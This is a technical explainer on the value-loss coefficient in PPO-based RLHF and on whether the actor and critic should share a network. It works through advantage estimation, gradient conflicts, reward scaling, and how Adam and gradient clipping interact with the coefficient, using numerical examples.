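# The value-loss coefficient and the choice of shared or separate actor and critic networks in RLHF

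## What the critic does in RLHF and the two ways to build it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Human labelers compare answers to the same prompt, developers fit a *reward model* to those comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The classic choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

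PPO trains two predictors together. The *policy*, or actor, is the language model itself. Given a prompt and the answer so far, it outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The *critic*, or value model, takes the same partial answer and estimates how much reward is still to come. These estimates help determine which tokens the policy makes more likely. Developers can build the critic as a small output layer on the policy's network or as a separate network. If the two share a network, a number called the value-loss coefficient sets how strongly the critic's training affects the weights they share.

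### Four models and one training step

A standard PPO run on a language model involves four models, of which only two learn anything.

| Model | Input | Output | During PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | prompt and answer so far | a probability for each next token | trained |
| Critic | prompt and answer so far | the reward still to come | trained |
| Reward model | prompt and finished answer | one score | frozen |
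| Reference model | prompt and answer so far | a probability for each next token | frozen |

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the most common setup, which has four models. The policy and the reference model both start as copies of one supervised model, a pretrained model that developers have further trained on example answers. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model. During training, the policy diverges from the reference model and the critic from the reward model.

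One step of training runs as follows.

1. The policy generates an answer to each prompt in a batch, token by token.
2. The reward model reads each finished answer and gives it a score $R$.
3. The reference model computes the probability it would have given to each of those tokens, and the training program subtracts a penalty wherever the policy has drifted from it.
4. The critic predicts the reward still to come at every position in the answer, and the program combines predictions and rewards into an *advantage* for each token.
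5. The program updates the policy with the advantages, updates the critic on its prediction errors, and starts again with fresh answers.

The penalty in step 3 takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write $y_t$ for the $t$-th token and $s_t$ for everything before it, prompt included. The reward for a token is then

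$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \big(R \text{ if } y_t \text{ is the last token}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ a small constant. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned to judge. The charge per token is slight. With $\beta = 0.02$, the setting that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a token that the policy has made twice as likely as the reference model does costs about 0.014.

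Apart from that penalty, all the reward comes at the last token. In a 40-token summary, the first 39 tokens get no score of their own, and the score at the fortieth is for the whole summary. The critic is used to assign credit for that score to the tokens responsible for it.

### Return, value and advantage

The *return* from a position is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the answer:

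$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, virtually all RLHF code sets it to 1, because the score applies to the whole answer and there is no principled reason to give early tokens less credit.

The *value* $V(s_t)$ is the average return from $s_t$ if the current policy writes the rest. The *advantage* of a token is how much better the policy can expect to do after choosing it than it could expect before. For text this takes a very simple form. A chosen token is appended to the answer and nothing else happens, so

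$$A(s_t, y_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. Weighting tokens by the raw return instead would move the policy in the same direction on average, but the individual updates would be far noisier.

Nobody knows the true values. The program has only the critic's estimates, and the usual way of turning them into advantages is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. With $V$ now standing for the critic's prediction,

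$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, also between 0 and 1, trades bias against variance. At $\lambda = 0$ only $\delta_t$ remains, so each token gets credit for the change it caused in the critic's prediction. This estimate gives an unbiased policy gradient only if the critic is exact. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus $V(s_t)$, so each token's credit depends on everything that happened after it. This estimate has much higher variance, but it gives an unbiased policy gradient however poor the critic is. Schulman and colleagues add that a $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas a $\gamma$ below 1 does so even with a perfect critic. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common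 default for $\lambda$ in language-model training, which puts heavy weight on the observed outcome.

The advantages then enter PPO's clipped objective, which the policy update maximizes:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

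The objective increases as each token's probability moves in the direction of its advantage, but stops increasing once the probability has moved that way by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, for instance 0.2, from its value when the policy generated the answer. Clipping has an effect only when the program takes several gradient steps on one batch, because the ratio $\rho_t$ is exactly 1 at the first step. Lambert reports that one to four steps are common.

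### A three-token answer

Suppose the policy writes a three-token answer and the reward model gives it a score of 1. Every answer to this prompt scores either 0 or 1, $\gamma = 1$, and we ignore the KL penalty. Suppose also that the critic's values are exactly right. The value is 0.5 before the first token, because half of the policy's answers to this prompt score 1. It rises to 0.6 after the first token and 0.8 after the second, because 60% of answers that begin with this first token score 1, as do 80% of those that begin with the first two. After the last token the value is 0, because no reward remains.

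| Token | Reward | Critic's prediction before the token | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

The column for $\lambda = 0.95$ is easiest to calculate from the last token backward. The third token gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The second gets its own step of 0.2 plus 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.39, and the first gets 0.1 plus 0.95 × 0.39, or about 0.47.

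With a perfect critic, the column for $\lambda = 0$ gives the true advantages. The first token raised the chance of success by 0.1, so its advantage is 0.1. At $\lambda = 1$ the same token gets 0.5, most of which comes from the tokens that followed. In another sample the same first token might lead to a failed answer, and its advantage would then be −0.5. With six successes and four failures in every ten samples, the average is 0.1, so the $\lambda = 1$ estimate is correct on average but needs many samples to be accurate. The benefit of a good critic is that fewer samples are needed.

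Now let one prediction go wrong. Before the third token the critic outputs 1.2 instead of 0.8. (Nothing stops it from exceeding 1, as its output is an unbounded number.)

| Token | Reward | Critic's prediction before the token | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | **1.2** | −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.2 |

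The third token completed an answer that earned full marks, but the update makes that token less likely, and pushes as strongly as it should have pushed in the opposite direction. Clipping does not correct this, because it limits how far a probability moves whether or not the direction is right. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the third token's own term keeps lowering the token's probability until it reaches 80% of its old value.

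The error lowers the third token's advantage by 0.4 in this sample, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Over many samples, this adds noise and slows learning but does not change the average gradient, because every token that could have come third has its advantage lowered by the same amount, and equal shifts cancel. The second token's advantage rises by $(1-\lambda) \times 0.4$, which is 0 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.02 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 0.4 at $\lambda = 0$, where its advantage triples. This error does not average away, because it affects only the token that leads to the overrated position and recurs in every sample that passes through that position. A $\lambda$ near 1 therefore protects against a bad critic, but it increases variance.

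The critic learns from the same answer. Its target at each position is an estimate of the return, commonly the advantage plus the old prediction, and its loss is the squared difference between prediction and target. For the third position the target is −0.2 + 1.2 = 1.0, so the update moves the prediction down from 1.2 towards 1.0. The prediction will settle near the correct 0.8 only after the critic has also been trained on answers that reached this point and failed. The policy update treats the advantages as constants, so no gradient from the policy's loss flows through them into the critic.

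A critic is optional. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO for training models to reason, generates several answers to each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. In the example above, an average of 0.5 would give all three tokens the same credit of 0.5 (before GRPO rescales by the spread of the scores), even though one token added 0.1 and the others added 0.2 each. Dropping the critic saves memory and simplifies training at large scale, but *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists finer credit assignment among the reasons PPO with a critic remains relevant.

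### The reward model and the critic

The critic and the reward model estimate different things, but they are easy to confuse because they are built alike. Both are usually transformers, the standard architecture of language models, and both output a single number instead of probabilities for tokens. Ouyang and colleagues built both by replacing the final layer of a GPT-3 model with one that outputs a scalar, and they started the critic from the reward model's weights.

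The critic estimates the value of an unfinished answer, which depends on how the policy is likely to finish it. Suppose the answer so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the reward model, which scores only finished answers, gives 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". If the policy writes "Canberra" 60% of the time, the value of the unfinished answer is 0.6. If training raises that to 90%, the value rises to 0.9, even though the reward model's scores have not changed. A critic that still estimated 0.6 would give "Canberra" an advantage of 0.4 instead of the correct 0.1.

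Besta and colleagues describe the frozen reward model as a fixed stand-in for the quality of an answer, which gives the policy a stationary target, while the critic must keep learning to follow the returns of a policy that changes with every batch. Some reward models, called process reward models, score intermediate steps of an answer, which makes them a little more like critics. But they also stay frozen, and they score the work done so far, whereas a critic predicts the reward the current policy will get from that point on.

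### One backbone or two

Developers also have to decide where to put the critic. A transformer consists of a deep stack of layers, its *backbone*, which turns each token into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and a thin output layer, or *head*, which turns the hidden state into the desired prediction. The policy's head produces token probabilities. A *value head* produces the critic's prediction. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it needs only about 4,096 weights, in a model that may have billions.

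The smaller design adds a value head to the policy's backbone, so one pass through the network gives both the next-token probabilities and the value. Schulman and colleagues point out in their PPO paper that training this shared network needs a single loss that combines the policy's objective with the critic's error. The value-loss coefficient is the weight on the critic's error. The other design gives the critic its own transformer. Stiennon and colleagues did this for their summarization models to protect the pretrained policy from the critic's updates, and their critic was the same size as the policy. The two networks can also differ in size. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, while its critic started from a reward model with 6 billion.

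In either design, a mistake by the critic affects the policy through the advantages, as with the −0.2 above. With a shared backbone, the gradient that moves the faulty prediction from 1.2 towards 1.0 also changes the layers from which the policy computes its token probabilities, which may make them better or worse. Using a separate transformer for the critic prevents this second effect but requires storing and training another full set of weights.

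## How the value-loss coefficient acts on shared and on separate parameters

For a network that serves as both policy and critic, Schulman and colleagues combine everything into one objective:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[L^{\text{CLIP}}_t - c_1\,L^{\text{VF}}_t + c_2\,S[\pi](s_t)\Big], \qquad L^{\text{VF}}_t = \big(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2.$$

The first term is PPO's clipped objective. The second is the critic's squared error multiplied by the value-loss coefficient, $c_1$. It has a minus sign because training maximizes the whole expression and the error should shrink. The third term, $S$, is an entropy bonus that grows as the policy spreads its probability over more tokens, which encourages exploration. In experiments on seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues used a policy and a critic with no shared parameters, and they say that $c_1$ is then irrelevant. This is nearly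 true, with exceptions that come from the optimizer and from gradient clipping.

Most code minimizes a loss instead of maximizing an objective. Without the entropy bonus, that loss is

$$L = L_\pi + c\,L_V,$$

where $L_\pi$ is the clipped objective with its sign reversed and $L_V$ is the average over tokens of *half* the squared error. The half makes the derivative simpler. It also means that $c$ here is twice the paper's $c_1$ for the same training run.

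### What the head and the backbone receive

Take one position in an answer. Let $h$ be the backbone's hidden state there, $w$ the weights of the value head and $G$ the critic's target. A linear value head predicts $V = w \cdot h$, with error $e = V - G$ and loss $\ell = e^2/2$. The chain rule gives two gradients:

$$\nabla_w \ell = e\,h, \qquad \nabla_h \ell = e\,w.$$

The head receives the error times the hidden state $h$. The backbone receives the error times the head's weights, and backpropagation carries that signal to every backbone weight used to compute $h$.

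The head's gradient can be far larger than the gradient that enters the backbone. In *S3AC*, a method for training critics of reasoning models, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) start the head with random weights of typical size $1/(H+1)$, where $H$ is the length of the hidden state. With $H = 2{,}048$, the weight vector $w$ has a norm of about 0.022. If the numbers in the hidden state $h$ have a typical size of 1, its norm is about 45, so the head's gradient is some 2,000 times as large as the one that enters the backbone. They measured a similar imbalance in a 35-billion-parameter model, where the value head had only 2,048 weights but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm during the first 10 critic updates. A head that starts at exactly zero passes no gradient to the backbone on the first step.

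The gradient that reaches the backbone grows with the value head's weights, and in a shared network the policy uses the same hidden state. In the earlier example, the prediction was 1.2 and the target was 1.0, so the error is 0.2. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, $h = (1, 2)$, and the head's weights are $w = (0.6, 0.3)$. The gradient is then (0.2, 0.4) for the head's weights and (0.12, 0.06) for the hidden state. If an update to the backbone moves the hidden state by exactly minus its gradient, to (0.88, 1.94), the prediction falls from 1.2 to 1.11, closer to the target.

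Suppose the policy is choosing between two tokens, A and B. A's score, before the policy converts scores into probabilities, is the first number in $h$, and B's score is the second. The update to $h$ increases B's lead from 1.00 to 1.06 and its probability from 73.1% to 74.3%. A's score fell more than B's because the value head puts more weight on the first number, not because the reward favoured B. If $w$ had weighted the two numbers equally, both scores would have fallen by the same amount and the probabilities would not have changed. In a real network, the update changes weights rather than the hidden state directly, so the side effect also reaches other positions and other prompts.

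Write $g_\pi$ for the gradient of the policy loss on the shared backbone weights $\theta$, and $g_V$ for the gradient of the value loss on the same weights. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g_\pi + c\,g_V), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,c\;\overline{e\,h},$$

where the bar stands for the average over tokens. The coefficient therefore does two jobs. In the value head it sets the speed of learning, and in the backbone it sets the mixture of two gradients.

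With a small $c$, the policy loss mostly determines the updates to the shared backbone, but under plain gradient descent the value head also learns slowly. The critic's predictions then lag behind the changing policy, which adds noise to the advantages and, at $\lambda < 1$, bias. A large $c$ fits the critic to the returns faster, but it also means the shared layers are updated mainly to reduce the critic's error.

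PPO's clipping only partly protects against this. It can zero the policy's gradient for a token, but the value loss contains no probability ratio, so its gradient keeps moving the shared weights. The policy gradient can still counteract a critic update that moves a token's probability in the wrong direction, because Schulman and colleagues designed the objective to ignore a change in the ratio only when that change would improve the objective.

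### Two gradients on one backbone

An invented batch shows the trade-off in numbers. On the shared backbone, let the policy gradient have norm 1, the value gradient norm 5, and the angle between them a cosine of −0.2. Both are gradients of losses that training minimizes, so the negative cosine means that a step which lowers one loss tends to raise the other. Their inner product is $1 \times 5 \times (-0.2) = -1$. To first order, a small step lowers the two losses by

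$$\eta\,g_\pi \cdot (g_\pi + c\,g_V) = \eta\,(1 - c) \quad\text{and}\quad \eta\,g_V \cdot (g_\pi + c\,g_V) = \eta\,(25c - 1).$$

In the table, progress is the decrease in each loss divided by $\eta$. The critic's column includes only the decrease from updates to the backbone. Updates to the value head reduce the critic's loss further.

| c | Policy progress | Critic progress | Norm of the joint gradient | Factor if the program clips the norm to 1 | Policy progress after clipping |
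|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 11.5 | 2.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 24.0 | 4.90 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

At $c = 0.1$ the policy keeps 90% of the progress it would have made alone. At $c = 1$ it makes none, and any larger value makes the policy loss rise. Below $c = 0.04$, the policy's changes to the backbone worsen the critic's predictions faster than the value loss improves them. Between 0.04 and 1 both losses fall. The cosine varies from batch to batch, so $c = 1$ does not always stop the policy's progress. With a cosine of +0.2, the critic's gradient would help the policy, which would make $1 + c$ times the progress it would have made alone.

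The last two columns concern gradient clipping, which is different from PPO's clipping of probability ratios. Many programs compute the norm of the whole gradient and, if it exceeds a threshold, multiply every component by the factor that reduces the norm to the threshold. With a threshold of 1 and $c = 1$, that factor is 0.20, so the policy gradient is reduced to a fifth of its size even though its own norm was within the threshold. At $c = 0.5$, the conflict between the losses halves the policy's progress, and clipping then removes 60% of what remains.

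In practice, the joint norm also includes the gradients of the two output heads. Shen and colleagues trained a critic separate from the policy and found that the head's large gradient triggered clipping, which also shrank the much smaller gradient of the critic's backbone. In a shared network, a newly initialized value head would shrink the policy's gradient in the same way.

The value loss still changes the policy's behaviour when the cosine is 0. Policy progress is then 1 whatever the value of $c$, but the update also moves the backbone a distance proportional to $5c$ in a direction unrelated to the policy loss. The policy loss is an average over the batch, so it can stay level while individual token probabilities change. For example, a token with a positive advantage may become less likely in one answer while another becomes more likely in a different answer. The average also excludes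 prompts outside the batch.

For small steps, the KL divergence between the old and new policies grows with the square of the distance moved. If every direction in weight space affected the probabilities equally, an update at $c = 1$ would cause 26 times as much divergence as the policy gradient alone, because the squared length of the update is $1 + 25$. At $c = 0.1$ it would cause 1.25 times as much. To first order, the policy loss falls by the same amount in each case. When the extra movement takes the policy further from the reference model, the KL penalty rises with no gain in reward. Later policy updates can reverse this movement, but they require more samples.

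### Why no single coefficient suits every run

The norms of 1 and 5 depend on the units of the reward. Programs commonly normalize the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. OpenAI's original RLHF code did this, according to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces that code. Normalization makes the policy update insensitive to the scale of the reward, but the value loss still depends on that scale.

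Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by $k$, the KL penalty included, and lets the critic fit the new returns.

| Quantity | Changes by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Raw advantages | $k$ |
| Normalized advantages and policy gradient | 1 |
| Returns, predictions and errors $e$ | $k$ |
| Value-head weights $w$ | about $k$ |
| Value head's gradient, $e\,h$ | $k$ |
| Gradient entering the backbone, $e\,w$ | about $k^2$ |

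Once the critic has adjusted to the change, the backbone's gradient is larger by a factor of roughly $k^2$. One factor of $k$ comes from the error and the other from the head's weights, which must grow for the same hidden states to produce larger predictions. This result is approximate because changes in the hidden states may account for part of the increase in the predictions. Immediately after the change, only the error is larger, so the gradient grows by roughly $k$.

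In the example above, multiplying the rewards by 10 would raise the value gradient's norm from 5 to about 500. Policy progress at $c = 0.1$, which was small enough before, would then be $1 - 0.1 \times 500 \times 0.2 = -9$, so the update would raise the policy loss nine times as fast as the policy gradient alone would lower it. Reducing $c$ to $0.001$ would restore the old balance.

Under plain gradient descent, compensating for rewards 10 times larger by making the coefficient 100 times smaller slows the value head's learning. The head's weights have to move 10 times as far, but their gradient is a tenth of what it was, because it is 10 times larger before weighting and the coefficient is 100 times smaller. Relative to the distance, the head learns 100 times more slowly. Dividing the rewards by 10 restores both the backbone's balance and the head's speed, so it is better to adjust the reward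 scale.

Small changes in how rewards are scored also matter. Shen and colleagues score a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1. Scoring the same answers 1 and 0 would halve the spread of the returns and cut the fitted critic's gradient on a shared backbone to about a quarter. If a program does not normalize advantages, multiplying the rewards by $k$ also multiplies the policy gradient by $k$, so the balance between the policy and value gradients shifts by $k$ instead of $k^2$.

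Some training code normalizes the reward model's scores. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's code gave the reward model a gain and an offset so that its scores for the pretrained model's answers had mean 0 and variance 1. An older PPO trainer from Hugging Face could instead divide the scores by a running estimate of their standard deviation. Both methods make a coefficient chosen for one reward model more likely to work with another. The balance between the policy and value gradients still changes during training, because the value gradient also depends on the critic's errors, which shrink as the critic fits the returns and grow again when the policy changes quickly.

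### Settings that change the effective coefficient

Two programs can use the same nominal $c$ and weight the value loss very differently. The simplest reason is that some include a factor of one half in the value loss and others don't. The PPO paper leaves it out. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.ppo* shows that torchtune, a library for fine-tuning language models, includes it and then multiplies the loss by a coefficient that defaults to 0.1, which is equivalent to $c_1 = 0.05$ in the paper's notation.

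Averaging is a larger source of discrepancy. PyTorch's function takes separate masks for the policy loss and the value loss, which exclude the padding added to make short answers as long as the longest. Without a mask, it averages the loss over every position. Suppose an answer has 100 real tokens in a row of 400 positions, the critic's error at the padding is zero, and the developer supplies only the policy's mask. The program then divides the critic's total error by 400 instead of 100, which has the same effect as dividing $c$ by 4. Summing the value loss over each 100-token answer while averaging the policy loss would have the same effect as multiplying $c$ by 100.

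*Reward whitening* rescales the rewards themselves. OpenAI's code subtracts the mean of all the per-token rewards in a minibatch, divides by their standard deviation, and adds the mean back. Because the score arrives only at the last token, almost all of those rewards are close to zero. Their standard deviation is therefore small, and dividing by it makes the scores much larger. For example, if every answer has 25 tokens, half the answers score 1 and half score 0, and the KL penalty is ignored, the standard deviation over all tokens is 0.14. Whitening then widens the gap in return between a good answer and a bad one from 1 to about 7.1, which increases a fitted critic's backbone gradient about 51-fold.

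For answers of 100 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.071 and the increase is about 200-fold. Whitening thus makes the effective coefficient depend on answer length, so making answers four times as long roughly quadruples it even if $c$ is unchanged. The program recomputes the standard deviation for each minibatch, so the scale of the critic's targets also fluctuates during training.

*Value clipping* works in the opposite direction, switching off the value loss for some tokens. The program stores each prediction $V_{\text{old}}$ made before the update and computes

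$$\ell_{\text{clipped}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\Big\{(V - G)^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V,\,V_{\text{old}} - 0.2,\,V_{\text{old}} + 0.2) - G\big)^2\Big\}.$$

When a prediction has moved more than 0.2 towards its target without overshooting, the clipped error is larger than the unclipped one. The clipped error no longer depends on $V$, so it gives no gradient, and $c$ is effectively 0 for that token. A prediction that has moved away from its target keeps its full gradient. On the first step of a batch, $V$ equals $V_{\text{old}}$, so clipping has no effect.

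The limit of 0.2 on how far a value prediction can move in one batch is in units of reward. A prediction of 1.2 with a target of 1.0 can therefore reach its target. If the rewards are multiplied by 10, a prediction of 12 with a target of 10 stops at 11.8 for that batch, with nine tenths of its error left. Larger rewards thus increase the value-loss gradient at the start of each batch, but clipping reduces it to zero sooner.

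### Separate networks, Adam and joint clipping

If the critic has its own weights $\phi$, the policy loss does not depend on them and the value loss does not depend on the policy's weights. The combined loss splits into two independent updates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,g_\pi, \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - (\eta c)\,g_V.$$

When the actor and critic are separate networks trained with plain gradient descent, $c$ only multiplies the critic's learning rate. A coefficient of 0.1 with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ gives the same critic as a coefficient of 1 with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The value loss doesn't change the actor's parameters, so its gradient can't conflict with the policy gradient.

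Schulman and colleagues note that PPO usually performs better with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight. Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of a weight's gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of its square, and moves the weight by $-\eta\,\hat m / (\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by $c$ multiplies both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by $c$, so

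$$\text{step} = -\eta\,\frac{c\,\hat m}{c\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon} = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon/c}.$$

The coefficient cancels out of the optimizer's update except in the $\epsilon$ term. Lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.1 therefore has the same effect as raising $\epsilon$ tenfold, which matters only if the gradients are about as small as $\epsilon$.

In large models, the gradient for each weight can be small enough for Adam's $\epsilon$ to affect the critic's step size. A gradient of norm 1 spread evenly over a billion weights is about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ per weight. With a steady gradient of that size before scaling by the value-loss coefficient $c$, and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.1 shortens the critic's step by 0.3%. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the step falls from 76% of the learning rate to 24%, so a tenfold cut in the coefficient slows the critic about threefold.

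Hugging Face's reproduction gives some evidence that $\epsilon$ matters in RLHF. For the same nominal $\epsilon$, PyTorch's Adam uses a much smaller effective value early in training than TensorFlow's, which OpenAI had used. After two epochs of training on the same recorded answers and rewards, the approximate KL divergence between the initial and updated policies was 0.0024 with PyTorch's Adam and 0.0004 with OpenAI's original. The largest increases in a token's probability were 1.8-fold and 1.2-fold, respectively. The effect was stronger in GPT-2 XL than in the smallest GPT-2. The comparison varied the optimizer, not the coefficient, but it shows that $\epsilon$, the term through which $c$ acts, can be large enough to change the early updates.

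Adam also changes how $c$ acts in a shared network. The value head receives only the value gradient, so Adam's normalization nearly cancels $c$ there, and a low coefficient no longer makes the head learn slowly. In the backbone, Adam normalizes the sum $g_\pi + c\,g_V$, in which $c$ does not cancel. A large $c$ therefore increases the critic's share of each step without making the steps much longer. This weakens the main objection to a small coefficient, because the head can learn to predict returns at full speed while the policy gradient still determines most of the backbone's update, provided that the policy's hidden states already contain the information the critic needs.

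Gradient clipping can make $c$ matter again for separate networks. If a program computes one norm over both networks, the critic's error affects the policy's update even though the networks share no weights. In the running example, that norm is $\sqrt{1 + 25c^2}$, since gradients on different weights are perpendicular. At $c = 0.1$ the norm is 1.12, and clipping it to 1 leaves the policy gradient at 89% of its original size. At $c = 1$ the norm is 5.1, and clipping leaves the policy gradient at 20%.

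With plain gradient descent, this reduction in the policy gradient has the same effect as lowering the policy's learning rate. Adam would cancel a constant reduction, but clipping shrinks the policy gradient most on batches where the critic's error is large, so those batches count least in the policy's running averages. The two averages also adjust at different speeds. Suppose clipping holds a steady policy gradient at a fifth of its size for 500 steps, while the critic is still poor, and then stops. With Adam's usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, $\hat m$ recovers within about 20 steps while $\hat v$ still reflects the smaller gradients, so the policy's steps are temporarily about three times their normal length.

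The size of the gradient seems to matter little for the critic. Shen and colleagues pretrained critics for 256 steps, with three runs in which the gradient norm was clipped at 1 and three without clipping. Clipping rescaled the gradient in 99.7% of steps, yet the final value loss was 0.20 either way, as expected with an optimizer that normalizes its gradients. With a separate clipping threshold for the critic, the policy's gradient would not be rescaled along with the critic's.

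Whether $c$ can affect the policy therefore depends on how a library groups the two networks. TRL, Hugging Face's library for reinforcement learning on language models, formerly put a value head on the policy and by default used a single Adam optimizer for all trainable weights. The current trainer, documented in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, takes the critic as a separate model but still accepts one optimizer and logs one learning rate. Its value-loss coefficient, `vf_coef`, is 0.1 by default. If the optimizer is Adam, lowering `vf_coef` is a poor way to slow the critic's learning.

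Hugging Face's documentation lists no separate gradient-clipping threshold for the critic among the trainer's PPO settings, and it does not make clear whether the trainer clips the gradients of both networks together, by a single norm. Developers who tune `vf_coef` need to check the training loop of their installed version and the configuration of any distributed-training software that handles the clipping.

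Other libraries also keep a coefficient after separating the networks. NeMo RL, the subject of NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, trains a policy and a value function jointly. Its example configuration uses a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model as the critic and multiplies the critic's loss by 0.4. With a separate Adam optimizer and clipping threshold for the critic, changing the coefficient from 0.4 to 1 would make almost no difference to either network.

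## The case for one network with two heads

Schulman and colleagues designed PPO partly so that the policy and the value function could share parameters, which its predecessor, trust region policy optimization, did not allow. Sharing is more attractive for a language model than for a game-playing network, because the language model's backbone takes a lot of compute to run and is already trained.

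### What a second head costs

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied PPO to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and a hidden state of 1,280 numbers. A linear value head on that model has 1,280 weights and a bias, less than two millionths of the model's parameters. It needs 1,280 multiplications per token, compared with about 64 million for the policy's output layer, which scores 50,257 possible tokens.

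The larger saving is in passes through the backbone. By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much work as a forward pass, so a forward pass can count as one unit and a backward pass as two. After generating a batch of answers, the program runs the policy over it once to record the token probabilities. If it then takes four gradient steps on the whole batch, it runs the policy forward and backward four more times, for 13 units in all. The reference model and the reward model add one unit each. A separate critic as large as the policy adds another 13, which brings the total to 28. A value head computes its predictions from the policy's existing passes, so the total stays at about 15. These totals exclude generating the answers, which takes the same amount of compute in both designs.

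The saving from sharing depends on the size of the separate critic it replaces. InstructGPT's critic was about a thirtieth the size of its largest policy, so by this count it added less than half a unit. Compute is therefore a reason to avoid a full-size separate critic, but it hardly matters for a small one.

### Reading the policy's own hidden state

The policy computes its next token from its hidden state, so a value head that reads this state has direct access to information about how the answer will continue. A separate critic must infer that information from the text.

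In the earlier example, the policy completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", for a reward of 1, or "Sydney", for a reward of 0. The policy computes the probabilities of these answers from scores, and $z$ is the score for "Canberra" minus the score for "Sydney". When the probability of "Canberra" is 60%, $z$ is 0.41. Because $z$ is a linear function of the hidden state, a linear value head can reproduce it. A head that has learned $V = 0.5 + 0.25z$ correctly predicts a value of 0.60. If training then raises the probability of "Canberra" to 90%, $z$ rises to 2.20, and the head's prediction rises to 1.05 without further training of the head. The true value is 0.90, so the error is 0.15. A separate critic would still predict 0.60, an error of 0.30, until it had trained on answers from the new policy.

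The head overshoots because it is linear, while the probability is a curved function of the lead. A head with a hidden layer could fit the curve. The example is also favourable because the outcome depends on the next token. Twenty tokens earlier, the hidden state may contain little about which city the policy will name. A policy update can also change the hidden state in ways that make the head's predictions worse.

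A more ambitious claim is that training the critic improves the policy. The reward model scores each answer once, but the value loss provides a target at every token. Its gradient trains the backbone to distinguish partial answers likely to score high from those likely to score low, and the policy can use that distinction when it chooses a token. Networks that play games start from random weights and have to learn such features from scratch. Experiments on the Procgen games somewhat support this idea.

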